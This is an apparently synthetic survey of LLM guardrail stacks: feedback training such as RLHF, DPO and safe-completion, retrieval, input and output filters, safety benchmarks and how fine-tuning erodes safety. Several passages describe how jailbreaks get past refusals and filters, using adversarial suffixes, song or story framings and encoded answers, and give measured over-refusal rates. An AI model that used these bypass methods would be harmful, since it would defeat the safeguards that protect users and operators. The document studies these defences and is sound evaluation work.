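# Guardrail stacks of RLHF, retrieval and filtering for large language models, and their measured effects

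## The layers of a guardrail stack and how harm is counted

A guardrail stack is a set of safeguards placed in series around a large language model. A model trained only on web text will continue an abusive or dangerous passage much as it continues any other, so companies that sell products built on such models add protection in several places. They train the model further on human judgements of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), retrieve relevant documents and add them to its prompt (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), and filter its inputs and outputs.

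In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) divide such defences into those that alter the model and those that an operator adds around it, and they name filtering as the defence most widely used in production. They group the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, with training, although a prompt does not alter the model. Classifying layers by what each can change is more useful for following a request through a stack.

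### The path of a request

A household goods shop might run a chatbot for its customers. One customer asks, "How do I kill the smell in my washing machine?" Another asks, "Which two of your cleaners make a poisonous gas when mixed? I want to use it on my neighbour."

Both messages go first to the input filter, usually a safety classifier, which is a model that labels text safe or unsafe based on a probability. Bedrock Guardrails, a filter sold by Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, checks the message against all the operator's policies at once, according to its manual, *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If it finds a breach, the customer gets a message that the operator wrote in advance instead of an answer from the model. Some filters also edit messages. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the manual for a toolkit for building such checks, lists masking personal data as one use of an input check.

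The washing-machine question should pass despite the word "kill". The question about gas should be stopped here, and probably will be if it mentions the neighbour. But a careful parent might ask the same question without mentioning the neighbour. Mazeika and colleagues call such cases dual-intent. Because nobody can tell from the words alone whether an answer would do harm, they removed or rewrote these cases when they built their test, which the operator of a live chatbot cannot do.

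If the second message gets through, the retriever, the component that picks documents from a collection to match a query, searches the shop's files. It returns a care guide for the washing machine, but for the gas it may well return safety data sheets, because these list which products must never be mixed. The sheets are accurate and written to protect people, but they also contain the information a harmful answer needs.

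Whether retrieved passages are checked depends on how the operator has configured the stack. AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock* places the input check before retrieval and the next check after the model has answered. AWS's documentation also lets an operator limit the input check to the user's own words, leaving out search results, system instructions and earlier conversation. NVIDIA's toolkit offers separate checks on retrieved passages, the course of a dialogue and calls to outside tools, but NVIDIA says input and output checks are the most common. A stack with only those two doesn't check retrieved passages before they enter the prompt.

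The software then joins the system prompt, the passages and the customer's message into one text and sends it to the model. RLHF adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any prompt, long before this point, and they don't change during a conversation. The model answers the first customer from the care guide. It refuses the second if its training works for a question phrased this way and accompanied by these documents. Otherwise, it gives the second customer clear, polite instructions.

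The output filter comes last. The AWS product returns the answer unchanged, masks sensitive details in it, or replaces it with a prepared message. An output filter has an advantage over the input filter in doubtful cases because it can check the answer itself, which may be dangerous even when the question looks innocent. But Mazeika and colleagues cite earlier work pointing out that a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it would normally refuse, can lead the model to encode its answer so that it gets past the filter.

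Training changes the model's weights and so affects every answer, but it cannot account for a product recall announced this morning. Retrieval can, because it changes the prompt, but it affects only the current query and leaves the model's tendencies unchanged. Filters change only what gets through. Even behind a very good filter, the model is as likely to generate a harmful answer as it was before, and anyone who reaches it without going through the filter has no such protection.

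*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an automated agent that questions customers and routes them to the right kind of support. AWS's filter handles harmful and manipulative content, and custom controls block requests for unauthorised products, questions about internal processes and any message not in English. Another language model checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable and directs vulnerable customers to options such as a direct phone line to specialist staff. The developers tested the input filter on thousands of attack prompts and harmless examples, and the output filter on customer messages paired with good and bad replies. They also had people attack the agent through a copy of its web interface.

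### Toxicity and harmful answers

In research on language models, toxicity means abusive, hateful or threatening language. A harmful answer is one that gives what a safety policy forbids, whatever its tone. The courteous instructions for making gas are not toxic, because they contain no insult, slur or threat, but they are about as harmful as any reply a shop's chatbot can produce.

A milder case involves Tessa, a chatbot meant to help people with eating disorders. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* recounts that when a user said they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" A scorer of abusive language would find nothing abusive in that sentence. The reply is wrong because it answers a person in distress as if they had reported good news, and someone can only tell that by reading the user's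 message too.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured both properties in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They further trained small open models on ordinary question-and-answer data, then gave them 440 unsafe instructions from the SORRY-Bench test. A judge (the model or person that labels answers in an experiment) marked each instruction as fulfilled or refused. For the instructions that asked for hate speech, they also obtained a toxicity score from 0 to 1.

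The judge's labels and the toxicity scores disagreed in both directions. One prompt asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner. A model answered with a vague remark about the economy, which the judge marked as fulfilling the request but which scored only 0.040 for toxicity. Another prompt asked for the meanest possible thing to write about Asian students. The model refused and told the user to be ashamed. The refusal scored 0.548, presumably because it repeated words like "xenophobic" while scolding. The common cut-off of 0.5 would wrongly classify the refusal as toxic, though it would correctly classify the remark about the economy as non-toxic.

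The remark about the economy was harmless, so the study has no example of a reply that is both polite and dangerous. But it shows that compliance and toxicity are separate quantities, so a safeguard that lowers one won't necessarily lower the other.

### The test sets

Four collections of prompts turn up again and again in measurements of guardrails.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) contains 100,000 sentence openings taken from web text and tests whether a model completes them with toxic language. AdvBench contains 520 short prompts that openly ask for help with things like malware, fraud and weapons. HarmBench contains 510 forbidden behaviours, some with a supporting document or picture, and is used to compare both attacks on models and defences against them. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones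 ("kill a Python process") and 200 unsafe counterparts ("kill a person").

The benchmarks measure different things, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another. RealToxicityPrompts tests tone. Its prompts are sentence openings rather than requests, and about 22,000 of them are already toxic.

AdvBench has the opposite limitation because its requests are so blunt. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of test sets for malicious code, reports that safety-trained models in the original experiments refused the bare prompts almost every time, but adding computer-generated strings of characters to the end raised the attack success rate above 80 percent. A filter in front of such a model can therefore block almost no harmful requests that the model wouldn't already refuse when the prompts are bare. Many of the requests can also be fulfilled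 without a language model. Mazeika and colleagues report that one of them spent ten minutes searching Google for 20 randomly chosen items and found the necessary information for half. The search found it for none of the HarmBench items that come with a supporting document.

Researchers still use AdvBench, HarmBench and XSTest. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) tests models on all three, using XSTest's harmless prompts to detect needless refusals. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses AdvBench as its reference for requests that a trained model should refuse. XSTest was written for models but suits filters equally well, and *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses it to test whether a filter responds to the word "kill" or to the meaning of the sentence.

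HarmBench's main figure is the attack success rate. For a forbidden behaviour y and N test prompts x₁ to x_N written to elicit it,

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and c is a judge that returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if not. An attempt is enough. A program for recording someone's keystrokes counts even if it would not run, because the aim is to measure the safeguards and leave the model's skill out of it. Small choices matter more than one would expect: with the cruder judges of earlier work, which searched answers for set phrases, Mazeika and colleagues could move the rate by up to 30 percent just by changing how long an answer the model was allowed to write. In their first large comparison f was nearly always a model on its own. To measure a stack, f has to be the whole system, filters included.

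### Who does the labelling

Every rate in this field depends on a person or program labelling the answers. For tone, the usual labeller has been Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, and it scores each comment from 0 to 1.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool, and strongly criticizes it. The tool scores only the first 501 characters of a text and ignores its context. It rated an abusive word in Hindi at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Gehman and colleagues had read the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw fitted the scale to an artificial collection in which half the texts were toxic, so the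 score does not correspond to any real-world rate. They also object that researchers then use cutoffs of 0.5 or 0.7 with little justification.

The worst problem for anyone comparing results over time is that Jigsaw retrained the scorer without numbering the versions. When other researchers ran the same RealToxicityPrompts prompts through a later version, it labelled 49 percent fewer of them toxic. A company that had installed a new safeguard between the two dates could have wrongly credited it with much of a similar drop. Researchers can repeat such checks only until 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

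Researchers often use a specially trained safety classifier to judge whether an answer is harmful. Mazeika and colleagues made theirs by training a 13-billion-parameter chat model on labelled answers. They tested it and other classifiers on difficult cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies, and many of the classifiers from earlier papers did badly. Other researchers prompt a general-purpose large language model to judge the answers. This is quick to set up, but the result depends on the wording of the prompt and the version of the model.

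Researchers still use human labels as the standard for checking other judges. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, two annotators labelled each answer by hand and agreed on 94 to 98 percent of answers, depending on the model. This took three people for 450 prompts and a handful of models, which is largely why nobody labels answers to 100,000 prompts by hand. Different kinds of judges also disagree with one another, sometimes enough to change a study's conclusion.

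If the same classifier serves as both the output filter and the judge, every harmful answer it misses passes the filter and then counts as safe, so the stack gets a perfect score. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar loop in toxicity research, where researchers used Perspective to filter the training text and then to evaluate the models.

### Misses, false alarms and over-refusal

A filter can go wrong in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write these as conditional probabilities:

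miss rate = P(pass | harmful), false alarm rate = P(block | harmless).

They argue that pushing the miss rate down must cost something elsewhere, in blocked harmless text, poorer answers or delay. (They work for a company that sells a guardrail, though the argument does its product no special favours.)

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies, no filter can bring both error rates to zero. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block everything forbidden and pass everything allowed only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy, and for some policies no such algorithm exists. The proof does not establish how often errors occur in practice, and a filter could be wrong only once in a million messages without contradicting it.

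A filter with a low miss rate and a low false alarm rate can still block more harmless messages than harmful ones, because each rate has its own denominator. If the shop receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, a filter with a miss rate of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent stops 90 harmful messages and lets 10 through. It also stops 198 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so more than two thirds of the messages it blocks are harmless. Many papers report a single F1 score, which averages the share of blocked items that were harmful with the share of harmful items that were blocked. This score is convenient for ranking filters, but it doesn't show which of the two errors a filter makes more often.

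Over-refusal, the wider term, means refusing or blocking a harmless request at any layer. Röttger and colleagues found that a system prompt can cause it. Without a system prompt, a 2023 model from the French company Mistral fully refused only 0.8 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests. With a safety prompt added, it refused 9.6 percent of the safe prompts, including a question from someone who wanted to blow up a fake hospital for a film.

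Over-refusals also accumulate across the layers of a stack. If the input filter blocks 2 percent of harmless requests, the model refuses 3 percent of the rest, and the output filter blocks 1 percent of the resulting answers, then 5.9 percent of harmless requests go unanswered.

The operator decides what counts as harmless. The triage agent that blocks every message not in English makes no error under its own policy, though a customer who writes in Polish might disagree.

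### Relative and absolute reductions

Claims about guardrails usually give a percentage reduction in harmful answers, but the same percentage can mean very different numbers of harmful answers prevented. A 75 percent reduction may mean that harmful answers fell from 40 percent of the total to 10 percent, or from 0.4 percent to 0.1 percent. Over 10,000 requests, the first reduction prevents 3,000 harmful answers and the second prevents 30.

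The error rates explain why the two come apart. The share of requests that end with a harmful answer in front of the user is

P(the model gives a harmful answer) × (miss rate of the output filter).

A filter with a miss rate of 25 percent cuts harmful answers by 75 percent behind any model at all. How many answers that amounts to depends on the model. (Kuamr and colleagues blur this a little: they describe their miss rate in words as the chance that harmful content is generated and then accepted, which is the whole product, while their formula gives only the second factor.)

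The relative figure can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Gehman and colleagues further trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, on non-toxic text and measured how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| | Before | After | Relative cut | Absolute cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, high starting rate | 40% | 10% | 75% | 30 points |
| Invented example, low starting rate | 0.4% | 0.1% | 75% | 0.3 points |
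| GPT-2 with no prompt | 33% | 9% | 73% | 24 points |
| GPT-2 with toxic prompts | 88% | 59% | 33% | 29 points |

The extra training's relative reduction in toxic output was more than twice as large with no prompt as with toxic prompts, but its absolute reduction was slightly larger with toxic prompts. After the training, the model still produced something toxic for 59 percent of the toxic prompts.

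The rule of one in 25 makes these percentages higher than the risk from a single continuation. The untreated GPT-2 reached 48 percent with harmless openings. If every continuation carried the same risk, about 2.6 percent each would be enough to produce that figure.

Chance affects all such comparisons. Fraser and colleagues trained the same small model on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the process. In the most extreme case, the resulting models fulfilled anywhere from 73 to 82 percent of unsafe instructions. If a safeguard lowers harmful answers on such a model by five points in a single run, the drop may be due to the seed rather than the safeguard.

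## How feedback training lowers harmful output

RLHF makes a model less likely to generate harmful answers, so fewer of them reach any output filter. Most versions follow the method OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps: people write example answers, people compare the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning trains the model towards the kind of answer they preferred.

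### From example answers to reinforcement learning

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, choosing them partly for their skill at spotting harmful text. The contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers (supervised fine-tuning).

For another 33,000 or so prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI used these pairs to train the reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. This formula links rewards to people's choices:

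P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the reward for answer A. The function σ turns any difference between rewards into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is the constant approximately equal to 2.718.

Suppose someone asks the household shop's chatbot how to make a poisonous gas. Answer A is a refusal and answer B gives instructions. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 0, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. Scores of 12 and 10 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller chose A, this penalty is 0.13 and the weights hardly change. If the labeller chose B, it is 2.13, and training pushes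 the two rewards closer together.

RLHF lowers harmful output only if the people comparing responses rate harmful ones lower. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, so a labeller might well have chosen the more harmful response if it was more helpful. The contractors were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. They also agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons.

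The last step needs no new human labels. The model answers prompts from a further set of about 31,000, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Leaving aside an extra term that OpenAI added to protect the model's other abilities, the algorithm maximises

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ].

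Here θ stands for the model's weights, E for an average over prompts x and the model's own answers y, and r(x, y) for the reward. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty lowers its reward by 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46.

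Training includes a drift penalty because a reward model is an imperfect substitute for people, and hard training against it can produce bad writing that scores well. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained small models to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier in place of human labellers. They then tried to reconstruct the reward from the trained models' answers and to train other models on the reconstruction. The model trained on their first, poorly fitted reconstruction went off topic, repeated itself or broke off in fragments like "Edit.And....", and it ended up more toxic than models trained on later reconstructions. This training included a drift penalty, so the penalty cannot make up for a bad reward.

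### Scoring help and harm separately

A single reward model has to trade helpfulness against safety, because a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous gas, can be helpful to the person who asked for it. Meta tried to avoid this trade-off in its 2023 chat model by training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. According to its technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as a safety prompt or the score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. In Meta's tests, the 0.15 cut-off caught only 55 percent of unsafe answers, but 89 percent of the answers it caught were unsafe. The safety reward model agreed with labellers 94 percent of the time when they thought one answer was significantly better, but only 55 percent of the time, slightly above chance, when they saw almost no difference.

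Dai, Pan and colleagues replaced this switch with a limit on harm in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They kept a reward model for helpfulness and added a cost model for harm. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, the cost model learns from two kinds of label: which of two answers is safer, and whether each one is safe or unsafe in itself. Training pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The goal is then to

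maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where c(x, y) is the cost of an answer and d is the highest average cost the developer will accept. The drift penalty still applies. In practice, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, the algorithm maximises the average of r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d) and adjusts λ, the weight on harm, as training goes on. λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under, so nobody has to decide in advance how much helpfulness one unit of harm is worth.

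Because the limit applies to the average cost, a model can satisfy it and still give a harmful answer. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. Some later methods tighten the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one that requires a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method applies the trade-off during text generation, without changing the model's weights.

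*BeaverTails* (2023) gives some early evidence that Safe RLHF works. After this training, Alpaca-7B, a small open model, gave answers to hostile prompts that a cost model generally scored as less harmful. This shows that training lowered the scores it was meant to lower, but not how many harmful answers remained.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It relies on some algebra. For any reward, the model that maximises the penalised objective is

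π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

A model's probabilities, compared with those of its starting version, therefore imply a reward. When this expression goes into the preference formula, the Z(x) terms cancel, because both answers have the same prompt. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, give the resulting training objective. Written out in full, the quantity to minimise is

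−log σ( β log[π_θ(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log[π_θ(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] ),

where A is the answer the labeller preferred. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made A ten times as likely as it was at the start and B a tenth as likely. The difference is then 0.46, which gives a preference probability of 0.61.

Developers can reduce harmful output by training a model on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer is the safer one. SafeDPO, a 2025 variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), includes the safety constraint from Safe RLHF.

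DPO's weakness is that its comparisons stay fixed while the model changes. Partway through training, the model no longer gives the answers that people compared, so it gets no feedback on its newer mistakes. Online training solves this by sampling answers from the current model and scoring them with a reward model. Deng and colleagues calculate that online training takes more than 300 times as much computation as ordinary DPO.

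### Judging the answer instead of the request

Developers have often trained models to decide from the prompt whether to answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail, using OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The researchers asked o3 twice for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious, even though the details were equally dangerous in both cases.

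Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the answer instead. The reward is

r = h × s,

where s runs from 0 for a severe or definite breach of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance, and h runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, so no amount of helpfulness can compensate for a severe safety breach, whereas it could if the scores were added. For example, the careful parent might ask the shop's chatbot which cleaners make a poisonous gas. Detailed instructions for producing it might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. Advice to keep cleaners apart, air the room and call a poison helpline if anyone feels ill might score 0.7 and 1,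 for a reward of 0.7.

OpenAI's policy calls for a polite refusal when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move in research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal and is meant to make the rest of the reply more useful.

### Measured effects on toxicity and unsafe answers

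The early results for InstructGPT were modest. On RealToxicityPrompts, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt told the model to be respectful. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared in both Perspective API's scores and human ratings. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did, because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions.

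Meta reported a far larger effect for Llama 2 on ToxiGen, a test of hateful language about different groups. The 70-billion-parameter model gave toxic output 24.60 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 0.01 percent afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 21.25 percent to zero. These figures cover supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together, so they don't show how much RLHF contributed.

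Measured reductions also depend heavily on the test. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, compared the same two 7-billion-parameter models using a different classifier and 2,400 other prompts, mostly from RealToxicityPrompts. The toxic share fell from 9.2 to 6.3 percent. On the 1,000 prompts picked at random from RealToxicityPrompts, it rose slightly, from 2.2 to 2.8 percent. A developer could cite ToxiGen to say that fine-tuning had eliminated toxicity in this model, although the toxic share fell by only about a third on the 2,400 prompts.

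Deng and colleagues trained three open models on a public dataset of safety comparisons and tested them on three collections of hostile or risky prompts. Two safety classifiers labeled the answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers across the six combinations of prompt collection and classifier.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Online DPO |
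|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 41.1% | 28.0% | 25.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 38.4% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 26.1% | 25.6% | 10.8% | 4.8% |

(The paper prints 22.4 percent for Qwen after supervised fine-tuning, but its six results average 25.6.)

Ordinary DPO did little or no better than supervised fine-tuning on the two Llama models, but on Qwen it accounted for nearly all the improvement before online training. Online training lowered the unsafe share for every model on every test, whichever classifier judged the answers, so the direction of the overall effect is reliable. The levels are much less reliable. On one collection, one classifier labeled 13.5 percent of the smaller Llama model's answers unsafe after online training, and the other labeled 38.9 percent unsafe. The models also had little or no safety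 training before these experiments, which left more room for improvement than a finished commercial model would have.

Yuan and colleagues started from models that already had feedback training. They took about 9,000 prompts on sensitive topics from real ChatGPT use and had a reasoning model check the answers against OpenAI's policy. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones. But the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the gains can't all be attributed to safe-completion training.

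A fairer comparison used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, judged answers to prompts about illegal activity. They rated 13 percent of the refusal-trained version's answers unsafe, against 10 percent for the safe-completion version. The gain in helpfulness was larger. Reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53 percent of pairs and the refusal-trained version in 30 percent. In the automated grading, the safe-completion version did slightly worse in one category, malicious requests about illegal activity.

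The answers that still broke the policy also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the graders rated 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers as moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's. An attack success rate would not show this improvement, because it counts a vague hint and a full set of instructions the same way.

### Prompts the training did not cover

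Feedback training works best on prompts that resemble those used in training. When more than 350 people attacked Llama 2 in several rounds, they found that asking for a song, story or poem reliably got early versions to produce content they would otherwise refuse. Hiding the request in positive, empowering language also worked well. Both disguises make the prompt look less like those used to train the model to refuse.

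Meta used the testers' findings in further training. For the smallest model, successful attacks per tester fell from 1.8 to 0.45 an hour. This result covers only the attack methods these testers thought of. They also looked only at English output, and Meta warns that performance in other languages "remains fragile". Adding retrieved documents to a prompt can also weaken refusals.

A developer can cover more kinds of prompt by adding safety examples, but the model may also refuse more harmless requests. Meta increased its safety examples from none to about 100,000 while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples. Safety scores and wrongful refusals both rose, while average helpfulness scores held steady. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of prompts in the ordinary helpfulness test. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen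 because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

### What later fine-tuning can undo

An operator may fine-tune a finished model again. The household shop, for example, might train one on its past conversations with customers. This can undo some of the safety training, even if those conversations are harmless.

Hawkins and colleagues tested this with Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers that contains no deliberately toxic material. They trained for one pass through the data, updating only a small number of weights. The table shows the share of toxic outputs at each stage.

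| Model | Before the developer's tuning | After the developer's tuning | After further tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 lost almost all of their earlier improvement, and the first Gemma model became more toxic than it had been before Google's tuning. Llama 2 showed no credible change, but its earlier improvement had been the smallest.

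Fraser and colleagues found a similar problem with unsafe instructions. Their data came from Dolly and a second general-purpose dataset, and neither contained safety-related questions, yet compliance rose substantially in both of their small models. The range of 73 to 82 percent between random seeds came from a Llama model after four passes through Dolly. The paper shows the starting rates only in charts, so the exact size of the rise is harder to state than in the toxicity study. The paper also describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to versions without "Instruct" in their names. If the study used those versions, the models may have had little safety training to lose.

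In the same study, the researchers had the Llama model answer the questions in both datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It ended up complying with unsafe instructions much less often than after training on the human-written answers, and with the Dolly questions its compliance even fell below the starting rate after the first pass. The fine-tuning process was the same, so the difference must lie in the answers. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work by He and colleagues, who found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage.

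Developers who fine-tune models for customers can test the result before releasing it. OpenAI's fine-tuning service logs a check against its usage policies before a new model becomes available. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through this service, the new model complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original. But some of its answers were more toxic, including a threat to kill someone for voting, and the researchers had seen nothing like that from the original. A check that counts only refusals would have missed these toxic answers.

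Another approach is to screen the training data. *Optimus* (2025), a defence against toxicity that models pick up during fine-tuning, uses the refusals of a safety-trained Llama 2 model to detect toxic text. This should help when somebody has secretly added abusive text to a dataset, but it is unlikely to help with Dolly, which contains little or no toxic text.

An operator who downloads and fine-tunes an open model has no outside company checking the result, so they need to repeat the safety tests each time. Fine-tuning doesn't change separate filters, but it can give them more to catch. On the prompts Hawkins and colleagues used, an output filter behind the first Gemma model would have received eight times as many toxic answers after the Dolly training as before it.

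## Screening prompts before the model answers

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still decide which prompts reach it and what instructions go with them. Keyword rules, checks against a written policy and trained classifiers can each block a prompt before it reaches the model. If the operator only adds safety instructions to the system prompt, the model still receives everything the user wrote.

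### Word and pattern rules

A word rule checks whether a prompt contains a listed word or pattern. Patterns cover variants, so one entry can catch "kill", "kills" and "killing". The operator decides whether a match blocks the prompt, masks the word or sends the prompt on to another check. Such rules take almost no computing power, and anyone can see which one stopped a message. But they match spelling rather than meaning, so a rule against "kill" stops a question about how to kill the smell in a washing machine, while a customer who wants to hurt a neighbour can easily avoid the word.

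Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested a deliberately crude filter in front of six commercial online models. It redacted words such as "bomb" and "kill" and checked prompts for typical refusal phrases. Harmful answers to jailbreak prompts fell from 26.6 to 9.9 percent. But accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions also fell, from 89 percent to about 20, and the models met far fewer of the requirements in open-ended tasks. Much of the apparent safety therefore came from damaging prompts of every kind. A carefully written word list would do less damage but would probably stop fewer jailbreaks.

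Rules can also add up evidence instead of blocking a prompt on a single match. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) built such a scoring system for prompt injection, text written to override the operator's instructions. Wording that tells the model to drop its earlier instructions adds 3.6 points, signs of disguised text add 2.8, and the combination adds another 2.0, for a total of 8.4. Signs of a classroom or research setting subtract 1.2 points if the prompt contains nothing more suspicious. A role-play request for the steps of a text-message phishing scam scored only 0.9, because the system gives most of its points to attempts to override instructions and few to harmful topics.

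Hand-written rules can make a detector worse. Akinrele and Gowda trained a simple classifier that weighs the words and word pairs in a prompt, then tested it on attack prompts mixed with harmless ones that deliberately contained suspicious words such as "ignore" and "system". At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the classifier caught 54 percent of the attacks, but only 5 percent after they added flags for suspicious phrases.

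### Safety instructions in the system prompt

A safety instruction is text, such as "Do not help with anything illegal", that the software places in the prompt alongside the user's message. It makes the model more likely to refuse and less likely to give harmful answers. It does not label the prompt safe or unsafe, so the only output is the model's response. If the user's wording influences the model more than the operator's does, the model gives the harmful answer anyway.

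In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) tested a defense similar to a system prompt, a reminder before and after the user's message to be responsible and generate nothing harmful. They used 100 harmful instructions and counted a jailbreak as successful only if a judge gave the answer the highest score for harm. The table shows the success rates of DeepInception, which uses a fixed jailbreak template, and PAIR, which revises its prompts after failed attempts.

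| Model | Fixed template, no reminder | Fixed template, with reminder | Adaptive method, no reminder | Adaptive method, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 88% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 11% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 0% | 98% | 74% |

A three-sentence reminder nearly eliminated the fixed template's success but gave Qwen almost no protection against the adaptive method. It also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions by 34 percentage points, from 61.8 percent. The model's scores on easier science questions and school arithmetic hardly changed, so an operator who checked only those would have missed the drop.

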